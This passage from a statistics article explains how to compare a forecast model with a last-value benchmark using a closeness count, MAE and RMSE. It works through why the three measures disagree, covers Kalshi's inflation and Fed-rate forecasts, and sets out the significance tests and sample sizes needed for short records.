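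A cycle needs at least three forecasts, so it can't arise when an evaluator compares one model with the last value. But using the last value to rank several models can mislead. Suppose C in the table is the last-value forecast. B is nearer than C on two of the three events, while A is nearer than C on only one, so B has the higher closeness count. Yet A is nearer than B on two of the three events. To find out which model is usually nearer, the evaluator has to compare the models directly.

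Three forecasts cannot form a cycle if the same one is between the other two on every event. That forecast can never be the furthest from the outcome, and a cycle requires each of the three to be furthest at least once. Yatracos proves a related result for estimates that are fixed multiples of one another. When several models sometimes predict a rise and sometimes a fall, their order usually changes from event to event, so this argument no longer rules out cycles.

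### "Percent better" in forecasting competitions

The M-competition of 1982 compared forecasting methods on 1,001 economic and demographic series. Its measures had to work across different units, and one of them was the percentage of forecasts that beat a benchmark. Armstrong and Collopy used the competition's data to test six measures, including Percent Better, their version of the count of which forecast was nearer.

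They divided 90 annual series into five groups of 18. In each group, they ranked 11 forecasting methods by each measure, then checked whether the five groups' rankings agreed. They did the same with 101 quarterly series and 13 methods. Each series provided only one forecast at each horizon, so they counted series, not repeated events on one series.

In the table, the first column of figures is the average rank correlation between groups, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The second is the correlation with a consensus of all six measures on the full data. The third is the number of series each measure would need, for annual forecasts one year ahead, to reach the same statistical significance as Percent Better did with 18 series.

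| Measure | Agreement between groups | Agreement with consensus | Series needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.69 | 18 |
| Median ratio of the model's error to the last value's | 0.58 | 0.88 | 19 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.50 | 0.90 | 49 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.62 | 170 |

Percent Better gave the most consistent rankings, and RMSE the least. Much of RMSE's inconsistency came from pooling series in different units. The statistician Chris Chatfield had shown that five of the 1,001 series dominated the competition's RMSE rankings. That can't happen when all the events come from a single series, and Armstrong and Collopy limit their conclusions to comparisons across series. Their results are good evidence that a count resists outliers, but don't show that a count needs only a tenth as many events as RMSE to compare a model with the last value.

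Of the six measures, only RMSE agreed less well with the consensus than Percent Better did. Armstrong and Collopy think this is probably because Percent Better is the only one that ignores the size of the errors. The demographer Dennis Ahlburg objected to the test, arguing that a consensus is biased against any measure with a different purpose from the others and so deserves less weight. His commentary was published with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992).

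The correlations between the measures support this point. If Percent Better differed from the other five measures only because of noise, more data should have brought them together. But with all 90 annual series, its average correlation with the others was only 0.43 for forecasts one year ahead, while the others had an average correlation of 0.80 with one another. Percent Better's rankings were very consistent, so the difference came from what it measures, which is how often a method won.

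Armstrong and Collopy rated Percent Better "poor" for sensitivity, which matters when someone is adjusting a model. The count does not rise when a forecast that is already nearer than the last value becomes more accurate, or when a very large error shrinks until the forecast is almost as good as the last value. They also rated the measure poor for decision-making. Although it is consistent, they recommended other measures for adjusting models and for choosing between them.

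Hyndman and Koehler left out such percentages because they do not show the size of the errors, and rejected rankings of the competing methods for the same reason. A method's rank also depends on how many other methods are compared.

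## When the three measures disagree

If both forecasts have normally distributed errors that average zero, the same forecast should do better on MAE, RMSE and the closeness count, apart from chance. A lasting disagreement therefore means at least one forecast's errors are not normally distributed or do not average zero.

### Normal errors

Over many events, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE for any normal errors with mean zero, so the relative MAE equals the relative RMSE.

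For the count, let *a* be the model's error on an event and *b* the last value's, and assume that they are jointly normal. The model is nearer when *a*² is smaller than *b*². Since

*a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*)

this happens when the difference and the sum of the two errors have opposite signs. If *ρ* is the correlation between the difference and the sum,

Chance that the model is nearer = 1/2 − arcsin(*ρ*)/π

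If *X* is the difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the sum scaled in the same way is *ρX* + √(1 − *ρ*²)*Y*, where *Y* is another standard normal variable, independent of *X*. A point with coordinates *X* and *Y* is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The difference and the sum have opposite signs in two wedges on opposite sides of the origin, each with an angle of arccos(*ρ*). Together the wedges make up arccos(*ρ*)/π of the circle, which is the formula above.

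If the errors have standard deviations *σₘ* for the model and *σᵥ* for the last value, and a correlation of *r* with each other, then

*ρ* = (*σₘ*² − *σᵥ*²) / √[ (*σₘ*² + *σᵥ*²)² − 4*r*²*σₘ*²*σᵥ*² ]

This is negative when the model's errors have the smaller spread, so the model's forecast is nearer in more than half the events. The table shows how often it is nearer.

| Relative RMSE | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.99 |
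|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 52% | 52% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 54% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 58% | 65% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 73% | 83% | 94% |

A model whose RMSE is 20% lower than the last value's is nearer 57% of the time if the two forecasts' errors are unrelated, and 65% of the time if their correlation, *r*, is 0.9. If the correlation were perfect, the model's error would always be 0.8 times the last value's, so the model would always be nearer. For a model that makes the best use of its inputs, *r* equals the relative RMSE, so a relative RMSE of 0.80 gives the 61% found earlier.

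In *A note on normal correlation*, published two years after he proposed his closeness criterion, Pitman (1939) gave an exact test of whether two correlated normal variables have unequal variances. The test checks whether *ρ*, the correlation between the variables' sum and their difference, differs from zero.

A forecast with a modest advantage in RMSE usually has a narrow lead in the count of which forecast was nearer. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied 7,590 city-days of bets on Kalshi, a US exchange for wagers on future events. An hour after trading opened, the market's forecast of the next day's high had an RMSE of 2.44 °F, against 2.70 °F for the best public forecast. The two forecasts typically differed by about 1.5 °F, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.8 between their errors. If the errors were normally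 distributed, the market would have been nearer on about 56% of days. That lead is clear over thousands of days, but over eight days it would average about 4.5 wins to 3.5.

In the eight-event example, *ρ* is 0.25 (measuring the errors from zero). If the errors were normally distributed, we would expect the model to win 42% of the time, or between three and four events, but it won six.

Chance can also make the measures disagree. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are normal and unrelated. Over many events, all three measures will favour the same forecast about 69% of the time. The count will disagree with the other two 19% of the time, RMSE 9% and MAE 3%. More events don't change these percentages, because the gaps between the forecasts' scores shrink along with the noise. When two forecasts are nearly equal in accuracy, a disagreement among the measures therefore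 needs no special explanation.

### How much each event counts

The *loss difference* on an event is the last value's absolute or squared error minus the model's, so a positive figure favours the model. The closeness count uses only its sign. MAE uses the absolute loss difference, |*b*| − |*a*|. RMSE uses the squared version, which is the absolute one multiplied by the total size of the two misses:

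*b*² − *a*² = (|*b*| − |*a*|) × (|*b*| + |*a*|)

These are the figures for the eight-event example:

| Event | Absolute loss difference | Total of the two misses | Squared loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | −7 | 9 | −63 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum | 2 | | −28 |

The model's forecast was nearer to the outcome than the last known value in six events, by an average of 1.67 points, and farther away in two, by an average of 4 points. Its MAE is lower by 0.75 × 1.67 − 0.25 × 4, or 0.25 points. A model can be nearer in three events out of four and still have the higher MAE, if its average margin when farther away is more than three times its average margin when nearer.

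The RMSE comparison depends on event 6. If the model had missed it by less than 6 points, all three measures would have favoured the model. If it had missed by more than 10, MAE and RMSE would both have favoured the last value, though the count would still have been six to two in the model's favour. The model actually missed by 8 points, so MAE favours the model and RMSE favours the last value.

MAE and RMSE can also disagree without any such blunder. Suppose the last value misses two calm events by 2 points each and a turbulent one by 10, while the model misses them by 1, 1 and 11. The model has the lower MAE, because its errors total 13 against 14, but the higher RMSE, because its squared errors total 123 against 108. Being 1 point worse on the turbulent event adds 21 to the model's squared total, seven times the 3 it saves by being 1 point better on a calm event. An evaluator who sees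 this pattern should check whether the model usually does worse in turbulent periods, ideally identifying those periods by a sign that was visible in advance.

In the reverse of the eight-event example, a model often loses to the last value by a little and occasionally wins by a lot. Suppose the model always misses by 1 point, while the last value misses by 0.5 points 90% of the time and by 6 points the other 10%. The model is nearer only 10% of the time, but its MAE is 5% lower (1.00 against 1.05) and its RMSE is 49% lower (1.00 against 1.96).

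As this example shows, the forecast with the lower RMSE is not always nearer more often, even when the errors are symmetric. Jafari Jozani, Balakrishnan and Davies (2012), in *Some Pitman Closeness Properties Pertinent to Symmetric Populations*, derive the necessary and sufficient conditions for one symmetric estimator to be nearer more often than another.

A model that has a lower mean absolute error and root mean squared error than the last known value, but is nearer in only one of ten events, might be a valuable early warning of large changes, or it might have been lucky once. Before trusting the averages over the count, the evaluator should check whether the model missed other large changes or gave false alarms.

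### Bias and skewed outcomes

A steady bias makes a forecast's errors more similar in size, which narrows the gap between its MAE and RMSE. A biased model can therefore score well on RMSE and poorly on the other two measures.

Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 points too high on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 1, while the last value's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.4. If both sets of errors are normal and independent, the model has a lower RMSE than the last value (2.24 versus 2.40) but a higher MAE (2.02 versus 1.91), and it is nearer only about 44% of the time. Subtracting 2 from every forecast would reduce the model's MAE and RMSE to 42% of the last value's and make it nearer 75% of the time. If earlier events show the same bias, it would be a mistake to drop this model because it was nearer less than half the time.

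Skewed outcomes also cause disagreement, because predicting the median minimises MAE and predicting the mean minimises RMSE. On the invented index that usually falls by 1 point and sometimes rises by 4, always predicting the fall is nearer than the last value in 80% of events and has a lower MAE, but a higher RMSE. The large misses occur when the index jumps and the forecast does not. The eight-event example shows the same pattern for a different reason, since on event 6 the model forecast a jump of 7 points and the index fell by 1.

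A forecast of the mean can have the opposite problem. Suppose that each month a small insurer has a 90% chance of paying no claims and a 10% chance of paying $10 million. A model that forecasts the mean of $1 million every month has a 29% lower RMSE than the last value, $3.0 million against $4.2 million. Both have an MAE of $1.8 million, and the model is nearer in only 18% of months. Always forecasting zero, the median, would cut the MAE to $1.0 million. The model's errors average zero, so unlike the biased model it has no bias to correct. The insurer has to decide whether it needs a mean, for setting aside money, or a median.

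The table lists the common patterns. "Model" and "Last value" show which forecast each measure favours.

| MAE | RMSE | Count | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Last value | Model | A rare large miss by the model, or a median forecast of a skewed quantity | On the large misses, did the forecast jump or did the outcome? |
| Last value | Last value | Model | Larger or more frequent blunders | Were the model's predicted changes too big? |
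| Model | Model | Last value | A few large wins, or many unchanged outcomes | Do the averages still favour the model without its largest win? How many outcomes were unchanged? |
| Last value | Model | Last value | Steady bias, or a mean forecast of a skewed quantity | Do the model's errors average zero? |
| Level | Level | Model | Tiny predicted changes | What is the average size of the predicted changes? |

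Removing the largest win or loss is only a check on how much the result depends on it. The final score should still include it, because the event happened.

### Kalshi's inflation and interest-rate forecasts

Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, scored Kalshi's forecasts of economic data. Each contract pays $1 if a figure exceeds some threshold, so its price approximates the probability traders give that outcome. In July 2025, for example, a contract on the Federal Reserve's December interest rate being above 4.00% cost 40 cents, and one for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance of a rate above 4.00% but no higher than 4.25%. A full set of prices gives a probability distribution, and Diercks and colleagues took its mean, median and mode (the most likely outcome).

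Their benchmarks were the Bloomberg consensus of economists and, for interest rates, futures prices. Neither is the last value, so the results do not show how much Kalshi improves on repeating the latest figure. These were the errors for annual headline inflation on the day of release, in percentage points:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Kalshi mean | 0.069 | 0.080 (significant at 5%) |
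| Kalshi median | 0.063 (significant at 10%) | 0.083 |
| Kalshi mode | 0.063 (significant at 10%) | 0.087 |

All three Kalshi forecasts had lower MAE and RMSE than the consensus, but by the Diebold–Mariano test the median's gain was significant only on MAE and the mean's only on RMSE. As theory predicts, the median had a lower MAE than the mean and a higher RMSE, though the two differed by less than 0.01 points on each measure.

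Diercks and colleagues do not give the number of releases, but their error figures suggest it was 32. Inflation and the consensus are both published in tenths of a point, so every consensus error is a multiple of 0.1. If the same is true of the errors of Kalshi's median and mode, 32 is the only number of releases below 50 that fits all six reported MAEs and RMSEs. It is also the number of months from November 2022, when the first of these contracts appeared, to June 2025. With 32 releases, the consensus missed by 2.6 points in total and Kalshi's median by 2.0, so the median's whole advantage on MAE comes from a total difference of six tenths of a point.

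Kalshi's results were weaker for the other data. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, its median was worse than the consensus on both MAE and RMSE. For unemployment, its mode had a slightly lower MAE than the consensus (0.107 against 0.109) but a slightly higher RMSE (0.135 against 0.132). Neither difference was significant, so there is no reason to look for a cause. Across the three data series, three of the 18 comparisons were significant at 10%, and chance alone would produce about two. The headline inflation result is encouraging for Kalshi but not strong evidence.

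The interest-rate result looks much stronger. On the day of each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, Kalshi's median and mode matched the decision, so their MAE and RMSE were zero. The futures had an MAE of 0.010 points and an RMSE of 0.020, and the differences were significant at the 5% level. However, the paper attributes Kalshi's advantage to a single meeting, in September 2024, when traders were divided between a cut of 0.25 points and one of 0.50. Kalshi put more weight on 0.50, which was correct. In an interview for *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026), Katz also attributed much of the advantage to that meeting.

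Kalshi's median was exactly right for all 28 scheduled Federal Reserve meetings from January 2022 to June 2025, but September 2024 was a close call. If slightly more of the weight had been on the smaller cut, the median would have missed by 0.25 points at that meeting. Kalshi's MAE would then have been 0.009, still just below that of the futures, but its RMSE would have been 0.047, more than twice theirs. Kalshi would still have been nearer at any other meeting where the futures price was even slightly off, so the measures would have disagreed as they do in the eight-event example.

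The comparison with futures also favours the median because a futures price reflects the average expected rate. If traders see a small chance of another decision, that chance makes the futures price slightly off but does not move the median. It does move Kalshi's mean, which had the same MAE as the futures and a higher RMSE (0.030 against 0.020).

### Kalshi's claim of a 40% lower error

Kalshi's own figures are much more favourable. In December 2025, the company announced that its inflation forecasts had outperformed Wall Street's by 40% and matched or beaten the consensus on 85% of releases (Kalshi, 2025). The full study, republished in translation as Kalshi Research's *Three cobblers can outwit Zhuge Liang?* (2025), covers more than 25 monthly releases from February 2023 to mid-2025. It reports an MAE 40.1% lower than that of the consensus a week before release and 42.3% lower a day before.

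Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's MAE on the day of release was 15% below the consensus's using the mean and 22% below using the median. Kalshi's own study found a larger gain. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because both studies cover annual headline inflation over largely the same period and markets usually become more accurate as a release approaches. The studies may have differed in the consensus they used, the releases they included or how they turned prices into a forecast. Until someone reconciles the two, the lower figures deserve more weight, because Diercks and colleagues have published their code and Kalshi has a commercial interest in the result.

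The 85% depends on how ties are counted. Kalshi Research recorded a winner only if the two forecasts differed by at least 0.1 points after rounding, and on those releases the market's forecast a week ahead was nearer 75% of the time. For example, a market record of 12 wins, 4 losses and 11 ties in 27 releases would give 75% if ties were excluded and 85% if they were counted as wins for the market. Counting each tie as half a win would give 65%, and counting ties as wins for the consensus would give 44%.

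Kalshi also reports that its MAE was 50% lower than the consensus's a week before "shocks", and about the same in normal months. It defines a shock as a release that the consensus missed by more than 0.1 points. Choosing events by how far the consensus missed favours any rival forecast. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate, with normal and unrelated errors. On the half of events that the first forecast missed by most, the second will have a 37% lower MAE. On the other half, the second's MAE will be about two and a half times the first's. Kalshi's errors and the consensus's are probably related, which would make this effect smaller, but the shock figures still exaggerate Kalshi's advantage.

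*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) compares Kalshi's mean forecasts of monthly inflation with the last known value. It combines forecasts from seven points in time, between 30 days and one hour before each release. The table gives the RMSEs in percentage points.

| | Releases | Kalshi mean | Last value | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 44 | 0.169 | 0.331 | 0.274 |
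| Core inflation | 37 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.111 |

For headline inflation, Kalshi's RMSE was 49% lower than the last value's, partly because a single month's figure is noisy, but it was also 38% lower than the six-month average's. For core inflation, Kalshi's RMSE was only 3% lower than the last value's and 6% higher than the six-month average's. Angelini also gives Kalshi's MAE, 0.117 for headline and 0.094 for core, but gives no MAE for the benchmarks and no count of which forecast was nearer. Kalshi's errors varied more in size for headline inflation, where the RMSE was 1.44 times the MAE, than for core, where it was 1.26 times. A few months in which inflation changed sharply may therefore account for some of the 49%.

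## What a test can show with five, ten or forty events

A model with no advantage over the last value will be nearer on six or more of eight events about one time in seven. The six wins in the eight-event example are therefore weak evidence, even before considering the large miss on event 6. In a significance test, the evaluator assumes that the two forecasts are equally good and calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. This proportion is the *p-value*. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%.

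The calculations below assume that events are independent. Outcomes that share a cause, such as the results of different races on one election night, provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes.

### The sign test

The sign test treats each event as the toss of a fair coin. Eight events can produce 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The model wins all eight events in 1 of these sequences, seven in 8 and six in 28, so it wins six or more in 37. An evaluator who did not know in advance which forecast would do better should also count the 37 sequences in which the last value wins six or more. This *two-sided* test gives a p-value of 74/256 = 0.29 for six wins out of eight.

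The table gives the smallest number of wins that is significant at the two-sided 5% level, after dropping ties.

| Events | Wins needed | Share of events | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | – | 0.063 for 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.021 |
| 12 | 10 | 83% | 0.039 |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.041 |
| 40 | 27 | 68% | 0.038 |

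With five events, even a perfect record is not significant. The weather forecaster in the first section had an MAE about half that of the last value, but a record of six wins and one loss, after dropping ties, gives a p-value of 0.13.

Winning three events in four is stronger evidence when there are more events. The p-value is 0.29 for 6 of 8, 0.04 for 15 of 20 and 0.002 for 30 of 40.

With a p-value of 0.29, the eight events are consistent with the forecasts being equally good but don't prove it. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true win rate runs from 35% to 97%, so the model could be clearly worse than the last value on the count or could win almost every time. At a true rate of 35%, the model would win six or more of eight events about 2.5% of the time, and at 97% it would win six or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

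### Wins and losses drawn as a walk

DelSole and Tippett suggest plotting a running count of which forecast was nearer. The line goes up one step when the first forecast is nearer and down one step when the second is. If the first forecast was nearer in *k* of *n* events, the line's height is 2*k* − *n*. For two equally good forecasts, the height will be within about 2√*n* of zero 95% of the time.

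DelSole and Tippett applied this to forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A dozen or so climate models had forecast the sea-surface temperature of a region there about two and a half months ahead. DelSole and Tippett subtracted each model's average error over 1982–98 from its later forecasts, then started counting in 1999. Within a few years, one American model, CFSv2, was significantly worse than all the others. The likely reason was already known. Its operators had started feeding it new satellite data in October 1998, which changed its typical error and made the old correction wrong. When DelSole and Tippett started the walks in 1982 instead, the lines changed slope around 2000. A single total for the whole period would not have shown when the problem began.

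They also tested a version of the forecast that goes part of the way back to the average: a simple regression that forecast the index from one recent value, with a separate slope for each calendar month. From 1999 onwards, it was significantly nearer than the average of the climate models and every individual model except two Canadian ones. In a separate comparison covering 2011 to 2014, fewer than fifty months, it was significantly better than only one model. The shorter period could not have revealed most of the differences found in the longer one, even if they had persisted.

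In one ranking of forecast models, FLOR-A was not significantly different from NASA's model, and NASA's was not significantly different from an older model, CM2p1, but FLOR-A was significantly better than CM2p1. "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal", so two models can differ significantly from each other even if neither differs significantly from a third.

The 2√*n* band is too narrow for very short records. In the eight-event example, the walk reaches +5 after five events, just outside the band's limit of 4.5, but no result from five events is significant by the exact test. The exact table is as easy to use and avoids this problem.

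The band is also meant for a single test after a number of events chosen in advance. If two forecasts are equally good and an evaluator repeats the exact test after every event, stopping at the first significant result, there is an 11% chance of finding one within 20 events. The walk is useful for spotting when a model has changed, but an evaluator who picks a moment because the line looked impressive needs stronger evidence than the table requires.

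### Testing the average loss difference

Unlike the sign test, the Diebold–Mariano test takes the size of each win into account. If *d̄* is the average loss difference and *V* is the variance of the loss differences (dividing by *n*), the statistic for forecasts one period ahead is

DM = *d̄* / √(*V*/*n*)

In large samples, the result is significant if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In small samples this makes significance too easy to reach, because *V* is itself a rough estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two corrections. They multiply the statistic by a factor slightly below 1, and they replace the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. For one-period forecasts, the result is

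*t* = √(*n* − 1) × *d̄* / √*V*

This is the ordinary paired *t*-test from introductory statistics, applied to the loss differences.

The corrections matter most with samples this small. If the loss differences were normally distributed and the forecasts equally good, the uncorrected test would give a significant result 15% of the time with five events, 11% with eight and 6% with forty, instead of the intended 5%.

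In the eight-event example, the absolute loss differences average 0.25 points with a variance of 8.44, so *t* = 0.23 (p = 0.83). The squared loss differences average −3.5 with a variance of 519, so *t* = −0.41 (p = 0.70). With eight events, *t* has to be above 2.36 or below −2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. MAE and RMSE therefore disagree about which forecast is better, but both differences are well within the range of chance. The 95% interval for the model's true advantage in MAE runs from −2.3 to 2.8 points, which is very wide for two forecasts that miss by about 2 points on average.

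For forecasts several periods ahead, consecutive errors overlap, and the formula for *V* gets extra terms that can make the estimated variance negative. The statistic then requires the square root of a negative number. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated eight forecasts made six periods ahead and got a negative estimate over 40% of the time.

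Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, developed a version of the test for equal accuracy that is more reliable in small samples. With forty observations, one form of it requires a statistic of 2.45, instead of 1.96, for a difference to count as significant. They used it to compare the squared errors of the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* with those of the last known value. Over 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the survey was significantly more accurate at short horizons on all four variables tested: economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate.

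The results were less clear when Coroneo and Iacone split the period into three decades of forty quarters each. For current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016, the standard statistic was 2.83, which would normally be strong evidence. However, loss differences in successive quarters were strongly correlated, so the forty quarters contained much less information than forty independent events. Coroneo and Iacone's two versions of the statistic were 1.81 and 1.57, neither of them significant. For the Treasury bill rate in the same decade, their tests found no significant advantage at any horizon, and four quarters ahead the last value was slightly more accurate. They conclude that part of the survey's apparent superiority was spurious. The survey may well have been better in that decade too, but forty quarters were too few to establish it.

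### Flipping the signs

The *t*-test requires the loss differences to be roughly normal, or enough of them that normality doesn't matter. The eight-event example meets neither condition, as seven of its absolute differences are 1 or 2 points in size and the other is 7.

*Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy* (Luger, 2004) describes a test that works for any number of events and any shape of distribution, provided that the two forecasts' errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the labels "model" and "last value" would not change the probability of any set of errors. A loss difference of +7 is then as likely as one of −7. The evaluator keeps the sizes of the loss differences, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many combinations give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

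The differences in absolute loss in the example are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, −7, 2 and −1, with a total of 2. There are 256 ways to assign the signs. Every possible total is even, so only a total of zero is nearer zero than 2. The total is zero when the positive numbers add up to 9, half the sum of the eight numbers without their signs. If the 7 is positive, the other positive numbers must add up to 2, using either one of the four 2s or two of the three 1s, which gives 4 + 3 = 7 ways. By symmetry, there are seven more with the 7 negative. That leaves 242 combinations with totals at least as far from zero as 2, so the p-value is 242/256 = 0.95.

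For squared errors, the p-value is 254/256, or 0.99. Event 6 contributes 63 to the total and the other seven events at most 41 between them, so event 6 alone determines whether the total is positive or negative, and no combination of signs gives a total smaller than 22 in size. The real total, 28 in size, is close to that minimum.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that replaces the sizes with their ranks. Event 6 then counts for 8, the highest rank, while each 2-point win counts for an average rank of 5.5.

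| Test | Assumption if the forecasts are equally good | p-value, absolute errors | p-value, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Each is equally likely to be nearer | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Wilcoxon | Loss differences are symmetric around zero | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sign-flipping | Loss differences are symmetric around zero | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Paired *t* | Loss differences average zero and are roughly normal | 0.83 | 0.70 |

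None of these comes near 0.05, so the choice of test hardly matters here. With 40 events there are about a trillion combinations of signs, so Luger draws a random sample of them. In simulations with 8 to 64 events, this kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% and detected real differences about as well as an idealised Diebold–Mariano test. The uncorrected Diebold–Mariano test gave false positives more than 20% of the time in some cases. For one-period forecasts, the correction from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold worked well, though it was slightly too cautious with eight events.

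Sign-flipping is exact only if the assumption of symmetry holds, and a model that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot violates it. Suppose a model beats the last value by 1 point with a probability of 7/8 and loses by 7 points otherwise. Their expected absolute errors are equal, but in 34% of eight-event records the model wins every event by 1 point. The sign-flipping test then gives a p-value of 0.008 and the *t* statistic is infinite, so both wrongly suggest that the model has a lower expected absolute error. No test can account for a kind of miss that has not yet occurred. With forty events, the *t*-test still gives a significant result 12% of the time, nearly always in the model's favour. A sign test result in the model's favour would be correct, since the model is nearer more often.

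All these tests use paired data. It is a mistake to calculate the two RMSEs separately and compare them as if they came from different events. According to DelSole and Tippett's earlier paper, *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014), tests that do this are biased towards finding no difference, and the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts.

### How many events a real advantage needs

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. For each true win rate, the table shows how often the sign test would give a significant result in the model's favour, and how many events it would need for 80% power.

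| True win rate | 10 events | 20 events | 40 events | Events for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 3% | 8% | 12% | About 400 |
| 65% | 9% | 25% | 44% | About 85 |
| 80% | 38% | 80% | 98% | 20 |

The first two rates are for the models discussed earlier whose RMSE is 20% below the last value's, one with errors unrelated to the last value's and one with a correlation of 0.9. Most forecasters would be pleased with an improvement of that size, but a test based on the count of nearer forecasts would almost never detect it with ten events. A significant result from ten events requires an observed win rate of at least 90%, which would greatly exaggerate how often such a model wins.

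The Diebold–Mariano test on squared errors uses more of the information. For the same two models, it needs about 170 events instead of 400, and 45 instead of 85. That advantage depends on the errors being normally distributed and can disappear when a few misses are very large, because each one inflates the estimated variance. If the absolute loss differences in the eight-event example are typical, detecting an MAE advantage of 0.25 points with 80% power would take about 1,200 events, or 100 years of monthly index releases.

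Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much more accurate a model has to look before the difference is significant. He simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and found the ratio of error variances that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. The table converts his ratios for normally distributed errors into the smallest significant reduction in RMSE, assuming both forecasts are unbiased.

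| Events | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| 80 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 160 | 12% | 11% | 6% |

These thresholds are for a one-sided test, and those for a two-sided test would be somewhat higher. A model whose true advantage equals the threshold will reach it only about half the time. Fatter tails also raise the threshold. With forty events and unrelated errors, Ashley's simulations with a fat-tailed distribution imply a cut of 33% instead of 23%.

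Ashley concludes that a 20% cut in mean squared error (about 11% in RMSE) typically needs more than 100 events to be significant. He overstates the difficulty a little because he treats a variance ratio of 1.45 as a 45% reduction, when it is a 31% reduction. But the table supports his conclusion unless the two forecasts' errors are highly correlated, in which case about forty events may be enough.

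He also cites a real case in which two economists, Guerard and Thomakos, forecast the Dow Jones share index over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. Their model's mean squared error was 16% lower than if they had simply repeated the last value, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). It was only 8% lower than if they had assumed constant growth (p = 0.22). More than half of the model's gain over the last value could therefore have come from knowing that share prices tend to rise, and even 24 years of data were not enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the rest.

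Weather forecasters face the same problem with much smaller differences. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) describes a test in which the European weather centre ECMWF removed one satellite instrument from its forecasting system and compared the results with those of the full system. Errors in the five-day forecast of the height of an atmospheric pressure level varied from about 20 metres in summer to 65 in winter, but the two systems' errors rose and fell together, so the paired differences had a standard deviation of only 1.76 metres. Removing the instrument made the forecasts worse by an average of 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%. Even with pairing, a difference that small needs about 370 independent forecasts just to reach the threshold. Geer reports that the centre routinely uses at least 360, and that 60 forecasts can't establish a change smaller than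 1%.

### Dropping one event at a time

A simpler check for a short record is to leave out each event in turn and recalculate the scores. This requires no assumptions about distributions and shows whether the result depends on a single event.

| Event left out | Relative MAE | Relative RMSE | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 1.27 | 6 of 8 |
| 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 5 of 7 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 5 of 7 |
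| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 6 of 7 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 6 of 7 |

Without event 6, the model's MAE and RMSE are both less than half those of the last value, so the two measures no longer give opposite results. Leaving out instead any one of four ordinary wins for the model turns its 11% advantage in MAE into a tie. Of the three measures, the count of which forecast was nearer changes least when one event is left out.

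Even the results for the seven remaining events are inconclusive. The *t*-test now gives a p-value of 0.02 for both absolute and squared errors, but sign-flipping on the absolute errors gives 0.06 and the sign test gives 0.13. The evaluator would also need a good reason to exclude event 6, such as a misprint in the data, and not just that the forecast was bad.

Ashley describes a published comparison that was just as fragile. Two models of the American wheat market forecast domestic consumption over 16 quarters, and one had a mean squared error 19% lower than the other's. The difference was significant, with a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03, which is surprising for so few events. A plot of the errors showed that both models had missed by an extreme amount in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage was still 15%, but the typical p-value rose to 0.08. Ashley advises plotting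 the errors first and distrusting any result that seems too good to be true.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

A developer who chooses among the three measures after seeing the results can often find one that favours the model. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, with normal and unrelated errors, the 69% rate of agreement found earlier implies about a 34% chance that all three measures go against the model. The chance that at least one favours it is therefore about 66%, compared with 50% for a single measure chosen in advance.

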